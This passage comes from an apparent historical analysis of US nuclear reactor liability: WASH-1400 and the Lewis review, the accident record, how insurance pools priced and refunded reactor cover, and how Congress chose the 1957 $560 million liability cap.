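The two figures in each row may come from different accidents. The death figures also exclude later cancers. For an accident with a chance of one in a million, WASH-1400 estimated 170 fatal cancers a year. Over thirty years, that rate would mean about 5,000 deaths, far more than the early deaths in the same row.

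The old one-in-a-million belief did not distinguish how often a core melts from how often a melted core causes a catastrophe. WASH-1400 estimated that core melts were much more likely than previously believed and that catastrophes were less likely, with an accident causing ten or more early deaths expected only once in three million reactor-years.

WASH-1400's worst case is close to WASH-740's. It estimates 3,300 deaths, compared with 3,400 in WASH-740, and $14 billion in damage, compared with $7 billion. Most of the difference in damage reflects inflation, since consumer prices had almost doubled since 1957. WASH-1400 nevertheless says in its executive summary that earlier studies had led people to expect consequences that were too large. The main change was that WASH-1400 gave its worst case a probability of one in a billion.

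Nobody in 1957 could have drawn such a curve, which is the kind of evidence needed to judge a liability cap. When the final edition appeared, the law still capped liability at $560 million. Joining the points for property damage with straight lines on logarithmic scales gives a chance of about one in 500,000 per reactor-year of exceeding that cap, and expected property damage above it of about $1,200 per reactor-year. The team thought the true probabilities might be five times higher or lower, and the damage up to twice as large. At the high end of both ranges, the expected damage above the cap is about $21,000 per reactor-year. If these estimates were right, the cap saved the industry very little in expected claims, though it might still have mattered to a company that feared bankruptcy.

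### The Lewis review and the NRC's retreat

In its press release, the NRC called the study "a soundly based and impressive work" and repeated the most striking comparisons from the executive summary, including one that put the yearly chance of a reactor accident killing a given person living near a plant at one in five billion. Critics objected that the summary compared risks with long statistical records, such as air crashes, with estimates that nobody could check. Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with his doubts, and in July 1977 the NRC asked Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to lead an outside review. Lewis's group of seven included past critics and defenders of the study.

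Lewis and colleagues reported in September 1978. They thought the method was sound, since event trees and fault trees are "just an implementation of logic". They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the team's error bands, a factor of five in either direction, were too narrow. Lewis made the same distinction in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* and said he thought Rasmussen agreed.

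Some errors in WASH-1400 made reactors look too dangerous. WASH-1400 gave no credit for people's ability to improvise, although this had helped at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, when a fire burned through control cables and disabled several safety systems. It also borrowed cautious assumptions from reactor licensing. Other errors made reactors look too safe, above all the weak treatment of failures with a shared cause. Lewis and colleagues did not accept its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk.

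WASH-1400 often relied on sparse data, and in places the team inferred a whole range of failure rates from a handful of cases. They also analysed only two plants in detail, one of each main American type, and extended the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. One of the two plants had an automatic device, which many reactors lacked in 1975, that switched off certain pumps when a scram failed. The device cut the chance that such a failure would melt the core by a factor of ten.

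Nobody could prove that the team had found every important path to a meltdown either. In the three years since publication, no newly discovered path had doubled the estimated risk, which reassured some members of the group. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish. He had good reason. In 1975 reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a melt, which by the rule of three shows only that the rate was below about one in 67 per reactor-year. The estimate was 300 times lower, so it depended almost entirely on the trees being right.

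The review was less critical of the use of expert judgement. Lewis and colleagues compared it to betting on horses, where the odds match results remarkably well over many races because the bettors have so much experience. Engineers who had worked with valves for years could give useful estimates of how often valves fail. The group worried mainly about events that nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. No expert guessed the probability of a core melt itself for WASH-1400, whereas Brookhaven had asked the people it polled for WASH-740 for something very close to that.

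The review criticized the presentation most harshly. Readers could hardly follow any calculation from beginning to end, which made the work difficult for outsiders to check. According to a later history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the review also criticized the executive summary's "soothing tones". Lewis told the NRC that it was a public statement that reactors were safe rather than a summary.

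The nuclear industry viewed the estimates more favourably. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, had done its own reviews, and *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compares them with Lewis's. It argues that WASH-1400 had most likely overstated the risk, and that any understatement was by less than a factor of four. Lewis and colleagues would not set any such limit. Their caution seems better justified, given how much one averaging rule changed the control-rod estimate.

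On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the Lewis report's findings. It withdrew any endorsement of the WASH-1400 executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. Staff could no longer use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision, and they had to send the Lewis report with every copy of WASH-1400. In the same statement, the NRC still supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment.

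A risk assessment can rank accidents correctly even when its probabilities are wrong. Suppose an analyst underestimates the failure rates of all pumps and valves by a factor of three. The estimated probability of any path to a meltdown that depends on two of them failing will be nine times too low, but the order of those paths will be about right, and a regulator can still see which one to fix first. Rasmussen's team found a faulty valve arrangement that was the largest contributor to the estimated risk of a core melt at one of the plants it studied, and owners of similar reactors had dealt with it by 1978.

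Pricing insurance or deciding whether a cap is fair requires the actual probability, so a factor of nine matters much more for those tasks than for engineering. The NRC had given up the part of WASH-1400 that would have helped with liability, while keeping the part that helps engineers.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed to reduce the pressure in the reactor, but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

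The Three Mile Island accident was a small leak made worse by human error, a type of accident that WASH-1400 had ranked as a greater risk than a large pipe rupture. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that, given WASH-1400's findings, the NRC paid too little attention to small leaks, minor disturbances and operators' mistakes in its research and regulation. Wellock credits the accident with restoring the study's reputation.

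The accident supports WASH-1400's ranking of causes better than it supports the report's probability of a core melt. American plants had run for only about 400 reactor-years by then, so at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt by that date was 2 percent. Either the industry was unlucky or the estimate was too low. The comparison is also unfair to the estimate, because ending the count on the day of an accident makes the accident rate look as high as possible.

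WASH-1400's estimates of accident consequences have a mixed record. The study assumed that a melted core would eventually breach the containment, but at Three Mile Island even the steel vessel around the core held, and very little radioactive material reached the public. Yet the accident cost insurers about $71 million, at least 70 times the property damage that the study estimated for a typical core melt. The comparison is rough because the $71 million includes legal costs and types of claims that the study did not try to model. Insurers have to pay those too, so a good estimate of radioactive contamination can be a poor estimate of liability.

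### Later estimates and the accident record

The NRC repeated the exercise in *Severe Accident Risks*, usually called NUREG-1150, which it published in 1990. The new study covered five plants, including both of those in WASH-1400, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. It gave a separate core damage frequency for each, meaning the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that damage or melt the core. These are the average estimates for accidents that begin with a failure inside the plant:

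| Plant | Core damage frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Zion, Illinois | About 1 in 2,900 |
| Sequoyah, Tennessee | About 1 in 18,000 |
| Surry, Virginia | About 1 in 25,000 |
| Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania | About 1 in 220,000 |
| Grand Gulf, Mississippi | About 1 in 250,000 |

WASH-1400's estimate of one in 20,000 falls well within this range, but Zion's estimate is about 85 times Grand Gulf's. That spread supports Lewis's complaint about extending results from two plants to a hundred. An insurer charging every reactor the same premium would have undercharged some plants and overcharged others by a wide margin.

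NUREG-1150 also gave broader error ranges. For Peach Bottom, the central 90 percent of its core damage estimates ran from about one in 77,000 to one in 2.9 million, a factor of nearly 40. WASH-1400 had treated fires as negligible, but NUREG-1150 analyzed them separately and put the chance that a fire would damage Peach Bottom's core at about one in 50,000, more than four times the figure for failures inside the plant.

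Reactors have now run for long enough to compare all this with what happened. American power reactors have accumulated roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one melted core in a large water-cooled plant. The world total is roughly 20,000 reactor-years. It includes Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011, where the cores of three reactors melted after a tsunami flooded the site's backup power. The ranges below are 95 percent confidence intervals, which assume that the counted accidents were independent:

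| Record | Core melts | Observed rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 |
| World, counting Fukushima once | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000 |
| World, counting each Fukushima reactor | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 12,000 |

The American record of one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with WASH-1400. At the report's estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt over that period was 22 percent. At the older estimate of one in a million, the chance would have been only half a percent, so the record is strong evidence against that estimate. The record does little to distinguish one in 20,000 from one in 2,000, because a single accident is consistent with both rates.

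The worldwide record looks worse for the study. At its estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. There have been three if Fukushima counts as one accident, and five if its three reactors are counted separately. Three or more would happen by chance 8 percent of the time, and five or more less than half a percent of the time. The three reactors failed for the same reason, so counting them separately breaks the assumption of independence that the 95 percent interval requires. This is the same problem as the shared pumps, on the scale of a whole power station. But counting Fukushima once leaves out the fact that victims and insurers have to deal with all three releases.

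The global comparison is also somewhat unfair to Rasmussen's team, who studied American water-cooled reactors of the early 1970s. Chernobyl had a very different design. But the counts leave out several early or experimental reactors whose fuel partly melted, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966. WASH-1400's estimate of how often cores melt was probably right to within a factor of ten, and perhaps somewhat too low.

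The same check is impossible for the far end of the curve. Testing the claim that $14 billion accidents happen once in a billion reactor-years would require running 100 reactors for millions of years. Fukushima caused far more than $14 billion in damage, even after adjusting for inflation, but it involved three reactors at a Japanese plant that the study did not cover. The part of the curve that matters most for harm above a cap has therefore been tested least, and the little evidence there is suggests that the study's largest estimated loss was too small.

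### What PRA needs in order to work

PRA worked as well as it did because nuclear plants are unusually well suited to it. A large plant changes little over decades, and an analyst can trace every pipe on a drawing. If the owner changes the design, the fault and event trees have to change as well. WASH-1400 did not multiply its estimate by 1,000 to get the risk from the 1,000 reactors then expected by 2000, because those reactors would differ from the ones it had studied.

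The analyst must also know how the system can fail. Reactor physics helps a great deal, because large amounts of radioactive material can escape only if fuel melts, and fuel melts only if it produces more heat than the cooling removes. The team could therefore work backwards from a short list of physical causes, but it still missed the importance of fires. Fault trees also handle partial failures badly, because they represent a valve as either open or closed when a real valve may leak.

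Risk assessments need failure rates that apply to the conditions of an accident. A pump's failure record in a clean, cool building may be a poor guide to how it will behave in hot steam. Ageing also matters, since a failure rate measured in a plant's tenth year may be wrong by its fortieth. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that plant risk studies assumed that ageing did no damage, that pressure vessels could not fail, and that workers made far fewer mistakes than they really did. It pointed out that a brittle pressure vessel had forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close.

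The method also requires stable surroundings. Rasmussen's team could use past weather to estimate future weather because the reactor does not affect it. But a saboteur would respond to the reactor's design, choosing to disable both pumps because the fault tree shows that losing both is dangerous. Multiplying the pumps' ordinary failure rates does not estimate how often that would happen.

Congress had very little basis for estimating accident probabilities when it first capped nuclear liability in 1957. WASH-1400 acknowledges in its introduction that nobody could have calculated them then, even with the later methods, because engineers had not yet worked out the designs of the plants that the fault and event trees would have to describe.

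## How insurers priced reactors without accident data

Insurers had to commit their own money to reactors while engineers said that nobody could calculate the chance of an accident. They relied on judgement to decide how much cover to offer and what to charge for it, and on contract terms to limit their losses if that judgement was wrong.

### Where the first $60 million came from

In March 1955 the AEC cleared ten insurance executives to study its records and visit its facilities. Mazuzan and Walker recount that this Insurance Study Group reported in June that a reactor catastrophe was unlikely but could be worse than anything industry had known. The executives thought they could insure damage to the reactor itself much as they insured boilers. They worried most about third-party liability, meaning claims for injury or lost property from people outside the plant. They insisted that the government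 keep its reactor safety committee and strict licensing standards, so they were counting on the AEC to keep accidents rare.

By October 1955 the group thought insurers could probably write $25 million of liability cover for each plant. The largest companies together could not provide what the industry said it would need, so the group invited every American insurer to join a pool. Three pools had formed by May 1956. Two pools of stock (shareholder-owned) companies expected to offer about $50 million per plant between them, and a pool of mutual (policyholder-owned) companies hoped to add $11 million to $15 million. Mazuzan and Walker put the total at $60 million to $65 million for property and liability together, and say that no other American industry had ever been offered more than $15 million.

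That total seems to describe liability cover alone. Joseph Marrone wrote a history of the pools from the insurers' side in 1971, which Buchanan reprinted in *Selections from Nuclear Safety* (1974). According to Marrone, the stock companies' liability pool began in 1957 with $46.5 million and the mutual companies' pool with $13.5 million, for a total of $60 million. Separate property pools had about $60 million more. Bailey and colleagues also give $60 million as the first liability limit. The two liability amounts are so close to the 1956 figures of $50 million and $11 million to $15 million that the earlier figures probably left out most of the property cover, although capacity may instead have nearly doubled between May 1956 and 1957.

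Marrone also says that about $25 million of liability cover was generally available worldwide in 1957, a higher starting point than Mazuzan and Walker's. The pools had therefore raised the usual maximum to 2.4 times its earlier level on his figure, or four times on theirs.

The $60 million was the sum of what each company was willing to lose. Marrone writes that members chose amounts reflecting the largest loss they "could sustain with some equanimity". In 1970 these amounts ranged from $25,000 to $4.25 million. More than 200 American companies took part, and foreign insurers had provided about a third of the original $60 million.

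WASH-740 could not have been the basis for the pools' $60 million in liability cover, because they had made their offers by May 1956, two months before Senator Anderson asked for the study. When the study appeared in 1957, its worst case of $7 billion was more than 100 times the cover on offer, and the pools still opened at $60 million. A worst case of $700 million would probably have made no difference either, since it would not have changed how much their members could afford to lose.

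The insurers could manage without an accident probability partly because they knew the most they could lose. Because the operator's policy also covers its suppliers, claimants cannot collect on several policies for the same accident. Legal costs also count towards the policy's limit, which is unusual in liability insurance. Insurers told Bailey and colleagues that they could not have offered as much coverage without these terms.

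### How underwriters built a premium

The underwriters rated each reactor on six characteristics: its type, use, power, location, containment and operating history. Location mainly meant how many people lived nearby and how much their property was worth, though earthquakes and weather counted too. For operating history, the underwriters compared a reactor's radioactive releases, abnormal events and regulatory record with those of all the other reactors they insured. They lowered the premium for a good record and raised it for a bad one.

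Insurers used judgement to assign a number to each of six characteristics, then multiplied the numbers to get the price of the first $1 million of cover. None of the numbers was a calculated accident frequency, although several of the characteristics affect how likely an accident is.

A fixed scale then set the price of the remaining cover. Each additional $1 million of cover, up to $5 million, cost half as much as the first. The price per million kept falling in steps, and every million above $60 million cost 2 percent as much as the first. For a $200 million policy, the steps add up to 9.95 times the price of the first million.

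In 1998 the cheapest full policy for a power reactor cost $190,500 a year, for a rural site with one unit. If the scale alone produced that price, the first $1 million of cover accounted for about $19,100 of it. The table divides the premium between parts of the cover. The rate on line is the yearly premium divided by the cover it buys. The last column shows how often the premium could pay for a total loss of that part if none of it went to expenses.

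| Part of the cover | Yearly premium | Rate on line | Pays for one total loss in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | $81,400 | 0.81% | 120 years |
| Next $50 million | $55,500 | 0.11% | 900 years |
| Last $140 million | $53,600 | 0.04% | 2,600 years |

The insurers charged as if small claims were much more common than large ones, which is surely right. But their price scale was also a judgement. They charged the same for the 61st million dollars of cover as for the 200th, although a loss that reaches $200 million must be rarer than one that passes $60 million.

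A second or third reactor on the same site got a discount because it shared the policy limit with the first. The most expensive policy in 1998, for a large reactor at an urban site with several units, cost $722,500. The average was $410,000, or $2,050 per million dollars of coverage.

The most expensive policy cost less than four times as much as the cheapest, although NUREG-1150 had found an 85-fold difference in core damage frequency among only five plants. Insurers varied their prices mostly by reactor size and location, which determine how much harm a release could do, and made little attempt to reflect such large differences in accident probability.

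Underwriters charged the same price for every site when they could find nothing to distinguish one from another. For example, a separate policy covering nuclear workers' injury claims against companies other than their employers cost $23,100 per reactor in 1998, regardless of location.

### Refunds in place of data

The nuclear insurers had almost no claims to learn from, so they charged a premium they hoped was more than enough and promised to return what they didn't need.

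Under the insurers' Industry Credit Rating Plan, about 75 percent of each premium goes into a reserve that can pay only for claims and the cost of handling them. After ten years the insurers refund whatever is left. The other 25 percent covers administration, engineering, taxes, brokers' commissions and profit.

Bailey and colleagues list the premiums and refunds for every year. Here are some of them:

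| Premiums paid in | Total | Put in reserve | Refunded ten years later | Share of reserve refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $70,000 | $48,000 | $46,000 | 96% |
| 1968 | $3.1 million | $2.2 million | $2.2 million | 99% |
| 1969 | $3.4 million | $2.4 million | $2.1 million | 85% |
| 1970 | $4.2 million | $3.0 million | $0.9 million | 28% |
| 1976 | $15.4 million | $11.4 million | $4.2 million | 37% |
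| 1987 | $60.0 million | $45.0 million | $29.0 million | 65% |

Three Mile Island caused the drop in the middle of the table. In 1978, the year before the accident, the insurers returned nearly all of the 1968 reserve. In 1980 they returned little more than a quarter of the 1970 reserve. A utility that bought insurance in 1970 therefore helped pay for an accident at another company's plant nine years later.

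Insurers can use refunds to make up for missing accident data. From 1957 to 1987, policyholders paid $453 million, of which about $117 million went to expenses and profit and $336 million went into the reserve. The insurers later refunded $209 million of the reserve and kept about $127 million. By the end of 1997 they had paid almost the same amount, $131 million, in claims and related costs. The refunds made the underwriters' original guesses matter less, because the final price came close to actual claims plus a fixed share for running the business.

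The insurance still cost money after a full refund because the insurers kept the interest on the reserve. That interest was the largest part of their income from nuclear risks. At 6 percent, for example, $75 earns $59 in ten years.

The plan works well for losses the reserve can absorb, but in its early decades the reserve could not have absorbed a catastrophe. At the end of 1970, when a single policy could pay $82 million, it held about $18 million, according to Marrone. In the ten years before Three Mile Island, the insurers put about $78 million into the reserve. The accident cost them about nine-tenths of that sum, paid over many years. A loss of the full $140 million limit would have forced the insurers to use their own money.

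Refunds also don't show whether the insurers had charged enough to cover a catastrophe, because insurers returned the money after ten years without one, regardless of how likely a catastrophe had been.

As the reserve grew, policyholders negotiated lower prices. Total premiums peaked at $75.5 million in 1990, and the insurers cut their prices by 20 percent in 1991 and by another 15 percent in 1992. The arguments for cheaper cover were that claims had been low and the reserve was large enough. The utilities then asked for a ceiling on the reserve, which the insurers set at two full-limit losses, or $400 million. The utilities also wanted Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer they own, to take a share of the business, and the insurers agreed to let it take up to 45 percent by 1999.

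The mutual companies left the programme after more than forty years. They objected to the price cuts and to NEIL's share, since NEIL already insured the plants' property and would have to pay twice for one bad accident. They said their view of nuclear power as a risk had not changed.

### The claims record

By the end of 1970, the pools had received reports of 16 incidents. Most involved minor contamination, often during transport, although a worker died in a 1964 accident at a plant that processed enriched uranium. None of the claims came from the operation of a licensed reactor.

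Bailey and colleagues count 195 alleged incidents by the end of 1997. The insurers had spent $131.2 million on them:

| | Paid to claimants | Legal and other expenses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | $41.7 million | $28.0 million | $69.7 million |
| All other incidents | $3.6 million | $57.9 million | $61.5 million |

Excluding Three Mile Island, the insurers had spent $16 on lawyers and investigations for every dollar they paid to claimants. Eight class actions, some of them over Three Mile Island, had cost nearly $50 million to handle.

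After 1979, many claims did not arise from an identifiable accident. People said that years of low-level exposure had made them ill, or that their homes had lost value because a nuclear plant was nearby. Bailey and colleagues found no relationship between the amount of radiation in a claim and the cost of defending against it. A model of reactor physics could not have predicted these expenses, which depended on lawyers, courts and public fear.

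The payments for Three Mile Island also had little to do with radiation injuries. The insurers opened an office within a day and paid about $1.4 million to some 3,170 people for living expenses and lost wages. A 1981 settlement provided $20 million for economic harm to people and businesses within 25 miles, and $5 million for a public health fund. About 2,200 people filed injury claims in 1985 and 1986, but a federal court ruled against them in 1996, and they appealed.

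Only one of the 195 incidents led to a large loss, so they can help an insurer predict the cost of routine lawsuits but not the cost of accidents with losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

The nuclear insurers' loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums, suggests that they did not overcharge. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), a paper on using insurance to regulate frontier AI, Trout says that insurers usually aim for a ratio of 40 to 60 percent and that a lower ratio suggests overpricing. The nuclear insurers' claims up to 1997 came to about 13 percent of the premiums they had collected, but much of that money was due to be refunded to policyholders. Counting only the premiums from 1957 to 1987 and subtracting the refunds gives a ratio of about 54 percent, within the usual range.

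Neither ratio shows whether the insurers charged the right price for a catastrophe. One full loss of $200 million would have raised the 13 percent to 32 percent. The insurers may have overcharged for years or charged a fair price for an accident that didn't happen.

### Reading an accident rate out of a premium

Insurers' premiums might reflect knowledge about reactors that engineers lack. Trout cites a 1981 study that used premiums to infer that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. WASH-1400 had estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Trout describes the difference as two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100), but the estimates differ by a factor of 50.

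An accident frequency can be inferred from an insurance premium by assuming that the premium equals expected claims (the pure premium) and that every accident uses up the whole policy. The frequency is then the premium divided by the policy limit. The limit in 1981 was $160 million, so a frequency of one in 400 corresponds to a premium of $400,000 per reactor.

The premium totals lead to a similar estimate. The insurers collected $27.5 million in 1981, when about 75 American power reactors were operating. If all of it came from those reactors, each paid about $367,000, enough to cover one full loss in about 440 reactor-years. But some of the money came from fuel plants, suppliers and others and, more importantly, the insurers refunded half of it ten years later. Subtracting the refund changes the estimate to one full loss in about 860 reactor-years, although the reactors had not become any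 safer.

One in 400 fits the accident record of the time, since Three Mile Island happened after about 400 American reactor-years. But insurers had not simply recalculated their prices from that one event, because prices rose only modestly after it. The fit has also become much worse. At one full-limit loss per 400 reactor-years, the roughly 5,000 American reactor-years so far should have produced about twelve such losses, but there have been none.

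WASH-1400's estimate is a quarter of the American rate of core melts so far, while one in 400 is more than twelve times that rate. The comparison is rough, because a policy pays for many things besides core melts, and most core melts might cost far less than the limit. Still, it gives no reason to think the insurers estimated core melts better than the engineers did.

The same calculation can be done with recent prices. The NRC puts the average 2025 premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, a rate on line of 0.22 percent ($1.1 million ÷ $500 million). If insurers added nothing for expenses and every claim were for the full amount, these premiums would pay for one claim about every 450 site-years.

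The accident rate implied by the premium depends heavily on these assumptions. If a quarter of the premium goes to expenses and profit, as in 1998, the rest covers one full loss about every 600 years. If a typical serious accident costs half the limit, as Three Mile Island did, the whole premium covers one about every 230 years. The many small claims and lawsuits lower the implied rate of large accidents, since they use up part of the premium.

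The premium must also pay insurers for keeping money ready. Suppose, for illustration, that the insurers of 1998 held $200 million to cover one full loss anywhere in the country and wanted an extra 5 percent a year for tying it up. That is $10 million a year, or about $145,000 for each of their 69 policies on operating power reactor sites, which is more than a third of the average premium that year. They would need this money even if they were certain that no accident would happen. An insurer that distrusts its own estimates will add a further margin, and outsiders cannot see how large it is.

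The average premium for all sites, including those with several reactors, was about $1.5 million in 2025, a rate on line of 0.30 percent. In 1998 the average rate was 0.205 percent. The price per dollar of cover therefore rose by almost half, even though American reactors ran for well over 2,000 more reactor-years without another large claim. The insurers may have had good reasons, such as more expensive reinsurance or fear of terrorism after 2001. But if the premium measured the accident rate, the increase would mean that reactors had become much more dangerous.

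### Whether WASH-1400 changed the insurers' offer

WASH-1400 gave insurers their first detailed estimates of how often reactor accidents would happen and what they would cost. If these estimates had made insurers more confident, we might expect the pools to have offered much more cover soon after the draft came out in August 1974 or the final edition in October 1975.

The pools did raise their limit in 1974, 1975 and 1977. The next table sets these increases beside the earlier and later ones, and uses consumer prices to convert every limit into 1957 dollars:

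| Year | Liability limit | In 1957 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | $60 million |
| 1966 | $74 million | $64 million |
| 1969 | $82 million | $63 million |
| 1972 | $95 million | $64 million |
| 1974 | $110 million | $63 million |
| 1975 | $125 million | $65 million |
| 1977 | $140 million | $65 million |
| 1979 | $160 million | $62 million |
| 1988 | $200 million | $48 million |
| 1998 | $200 million | $34 million |
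| 2024 | $500 million | $45 million |

From 1966 to 1979, insurers raised their coverage limit by little more than inflation. The limit was worth $64 million in 1957 dollars before Rasmussen's team began work and $65 million after the final edition of its study came out. The percentage increase in 1972, before the study, was larger than the one in 1975. Three Mile Island had no obvious effect either, and the limit rose from $140 million to $160 million in the year of the accident.

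The amounts insurers offered provide no evidence that a probability estimate increased what they would put at risk. This doesn't prove that they ignored the study. It found that core melts were more frequent but milder than expected, and underwriters could have decided that the two findings cancelled out. Without the study, the limit might also have fallen behind inflation sooner.

Premiums are further evidence that insurers did not use WASH-1400's numbers directly. If a core melt happened once in 20,000 reactor-years and always used up a $200 million policy, expected claims from core melts would be $10,000 a year. In 1998, the lowest premium for any site was 19 times that amount.

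Demand better explains the later limits. The liability limit stayed at $200 million between 1988 and 1998, and Bailey and colleagues report that utilities had little interest in raising it, partly because the retrospective premiums already provided a second layer of cover. The utilities were more worried about their own plants, and over the same ten years the property cover available from utility-owned insurers rose from $1.3 billion to $3 billion. The property cover available in 1998 was fifteen times the first layer of liability cover, although an accident that destroyed a reactor could lead to claims on both kinds of policy.

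Limits also varied abroad. In the mid-1990s a Swiss plant carried the equivalent of $530 million of primary liability insurance and a German one $110 million, though Germany expected to raise its figure by changing its law. The American insurers said in 1998 that they could probably increase their limit by a significant percentage if Congress and the policyholders wanted. The American limit had reached $300 million by 2004, according to *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by the congressional auditors at GAO. The present limit of $500 million took effect on 1 January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society.

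## How Congress set the nuclear limit, from 1956 to today

The $560 million cap of 1957 had two parts. Private insurers would pay the first $60 million, which was all they offered, and the government promised to pay up to $500 million more. The government's figure did not come from WASH-740, the Brookhaven study. Senator Anderson had published the $500 million proposal before hearings opened on 15 May 1956, and he asked for the study two months later.

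### Halfway between zero and a billion

Anderson had run an insurance agency in New Mexico before he entered politics. In 1956 he chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the group of senators and representatives that wrote atomic legislation. Its staff director, James Ramey, suggested a limit of $500 million. According to Mazuzan and Walker, Ramey had no hard evidence of what a realistic amount would be. He picked that figure because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars, and Anderson readily accepted it.

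Anderson later defended the $500 million limit on political grounds. He doubted that Congress would pass what he called "a blank check", because some legislators worried about the budget. If the industry was unhappy with that amount, he said, "it might end up being satisfied with nothing at all".

In March 1956 Representative Sterling Cole introduced a bill with a different rule, which would have capped liability at twice the original cost of the plant. A plant's cost is a poor guide to how much harm an accident there would do, but it is a known figure.

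The industry wanted more than either man proposed. At a closed seminar that month, utilities and manufacturers argued that nobody could calculate how much damage was realistically possible, so only a complete indemnity would be enough. Consolidated Edison said it would build its reactor but not fuel it until the insurance problem was solved.

Congress could not easily wait for better data on accidents. Philip Sporn, president of the American Gas and Electric Corporation, pointed out that operating reactors would provide this data, but that companies would not operate them without some assurance that large claims could be paid. An advisory panel to the Joint Committee saw less urgency, and thought that at least two or three years remained before a lack of insurance would hold up any substantial private project.

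Congress also had in mind the 1947 disaster at Texas City, where a ship loaded with fertilizer exploded, killing and injuring thousands of people. Bailey and colleagues recount that after years of litigation, the courts held that neither the government nor anyone else was liable, and Congress eventually had to provide some money. The experience was a good reason to have a fund ready before a nuclear accident, but it did not show how large the fund should be.

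### The AEC's argument against any limit

The AEC's staff wanted the government to promise unlimited indemnity above the available private insurance. They considered a major accident so unlikely that nobody could calculate its probability in a way useful for insurance. They thought any limit would therefore be arbitrary and might leave victims without enough money. They also thought limiting liability might be unconstitutional.

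The staff had the same difficulty with the private layer. They considered basing the required insurance on a formula that used a plant's cost, its power, or the number of people nearby and the damage they might suffer. They concluded that the simple formulas left out important factors and the complicated ones needed too many arbitrary assumptions, so their bill set the requirement at the amount insurers would sell.

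At the May 1956 hearings, the AEC's Harold Price told the committee that $500 million or "any other particular figure" had "no sound basis". Commissioner Willard Libby then estimated that if a reactor producing 100 megawatts of heat released all its fission products, property damage would be between $50 million and $200 million, well below $500 million. Anderson asked whether there was any point in discussing damage above $500 million. Libby replied that he couldn't be sure his figures were upper limits.

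The utilities were planning much larger reactors than the one in Libby's example. On 13 June the AEC sent the committee new estimates, based on electrical output:

| Electrical output of the reactor | Property damage if all fission products escape |
|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | $130 million to $600 million |
| 200 megawatts | $180 million to $900 million |

Commonwealth Edison's Dresden plant was designed for 200 megawatts and Consolidated Edison's Indian Point plant for 265. Nine months before it saw WASH-740, the committee therefore had an official estimate that an accident at a planned reactor could cause more damage than the proposed $500 million cap would cover. It kept that amount anyway. Libby's lower figures may have made the amount easier to defend, but Ramey had chosen it before Libby testified.

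The AEC soon stopped arguing for unlimited indemnity. Its commissioners cared more about getting a law that year than about its terms, and they decided not to question the main features of Anderson's bill. The bill still failed to pass in 1956. House Republicans and some coal-state Democrats defeated a separate bill for government-built reactors, and the Democratic leadership then declined to bring up the indemnity bill. If Congress had passed it that July and the president had signed it, the $560 million figure would have become law before Brookhaven began its study.

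### WASH-740 and the debate of 1957

Anderson and Representative Melvin Price reintroduced their bills in January 1957 with only minor wording changes. The AEC received WASH-740 on 15 March, ten days before the hearings. By then the AEC was backing a limited indemnity, but Mazuzan and Walker point out that the study supported its earlier argument for unlimited indemnity, because Brookhaven had declined to put an upper limit on the damage.

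Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, presented WASH-740 to the committee both as evidence that a major accident was very unlikely and as a reason to pass the indemnity bill. The next day Francis McCune of General Electric said that his company would stop work on Dresden if Congress failed to pass the bill. When a committee member asked whether General Electric would leave the field altogether, McCune answered that there would be no market without liability protection.

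Chet Holifield was the only committee member to dissent. He had also opposed the bill in 1956, citing Libby's testimony and the refusal of "hardheaded insurance companies" to cover reactors fully. Now using the much larger figure in WASH-740, he argued that the government could become responsible for several billion dollars. That exceeded the $500 million the government had promised, but it was plausible if Congress later felt obliged to help the remaining victims.

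Few representatives seemed to care about the bill. The House had trouble keeping enough members present to conduct business, and it passed the bill on a voice vote. President Eisenhower signed it on 2 September 1957. The cap was 8 percent of the $7 billion in property damage that Brookhaven had estimated for its worst case.

Congress changed other parts of the bill, but nobody succeeded in changing the $500 million figure. After a dispute over a reactor planned near Detroit, Anderson added provisions that made the AEC's reactor safety committee permanent, required it to publish its reports, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these provisions but accepted them to get the indemnity.

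### Charging for the indemnity

The government also had to decide what to charge for the indemnity. The AEC's staff proposed $100 a year to cover paperwork and nothing for the indemnity, because they couldn't estimate the risk. The Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed proposed laws for the president, objected that the protection was worth money and giving it away would be a subsidy. The AEC then suggested a "reasonable" annual charge, to be set after looking at the insurers' premiums.

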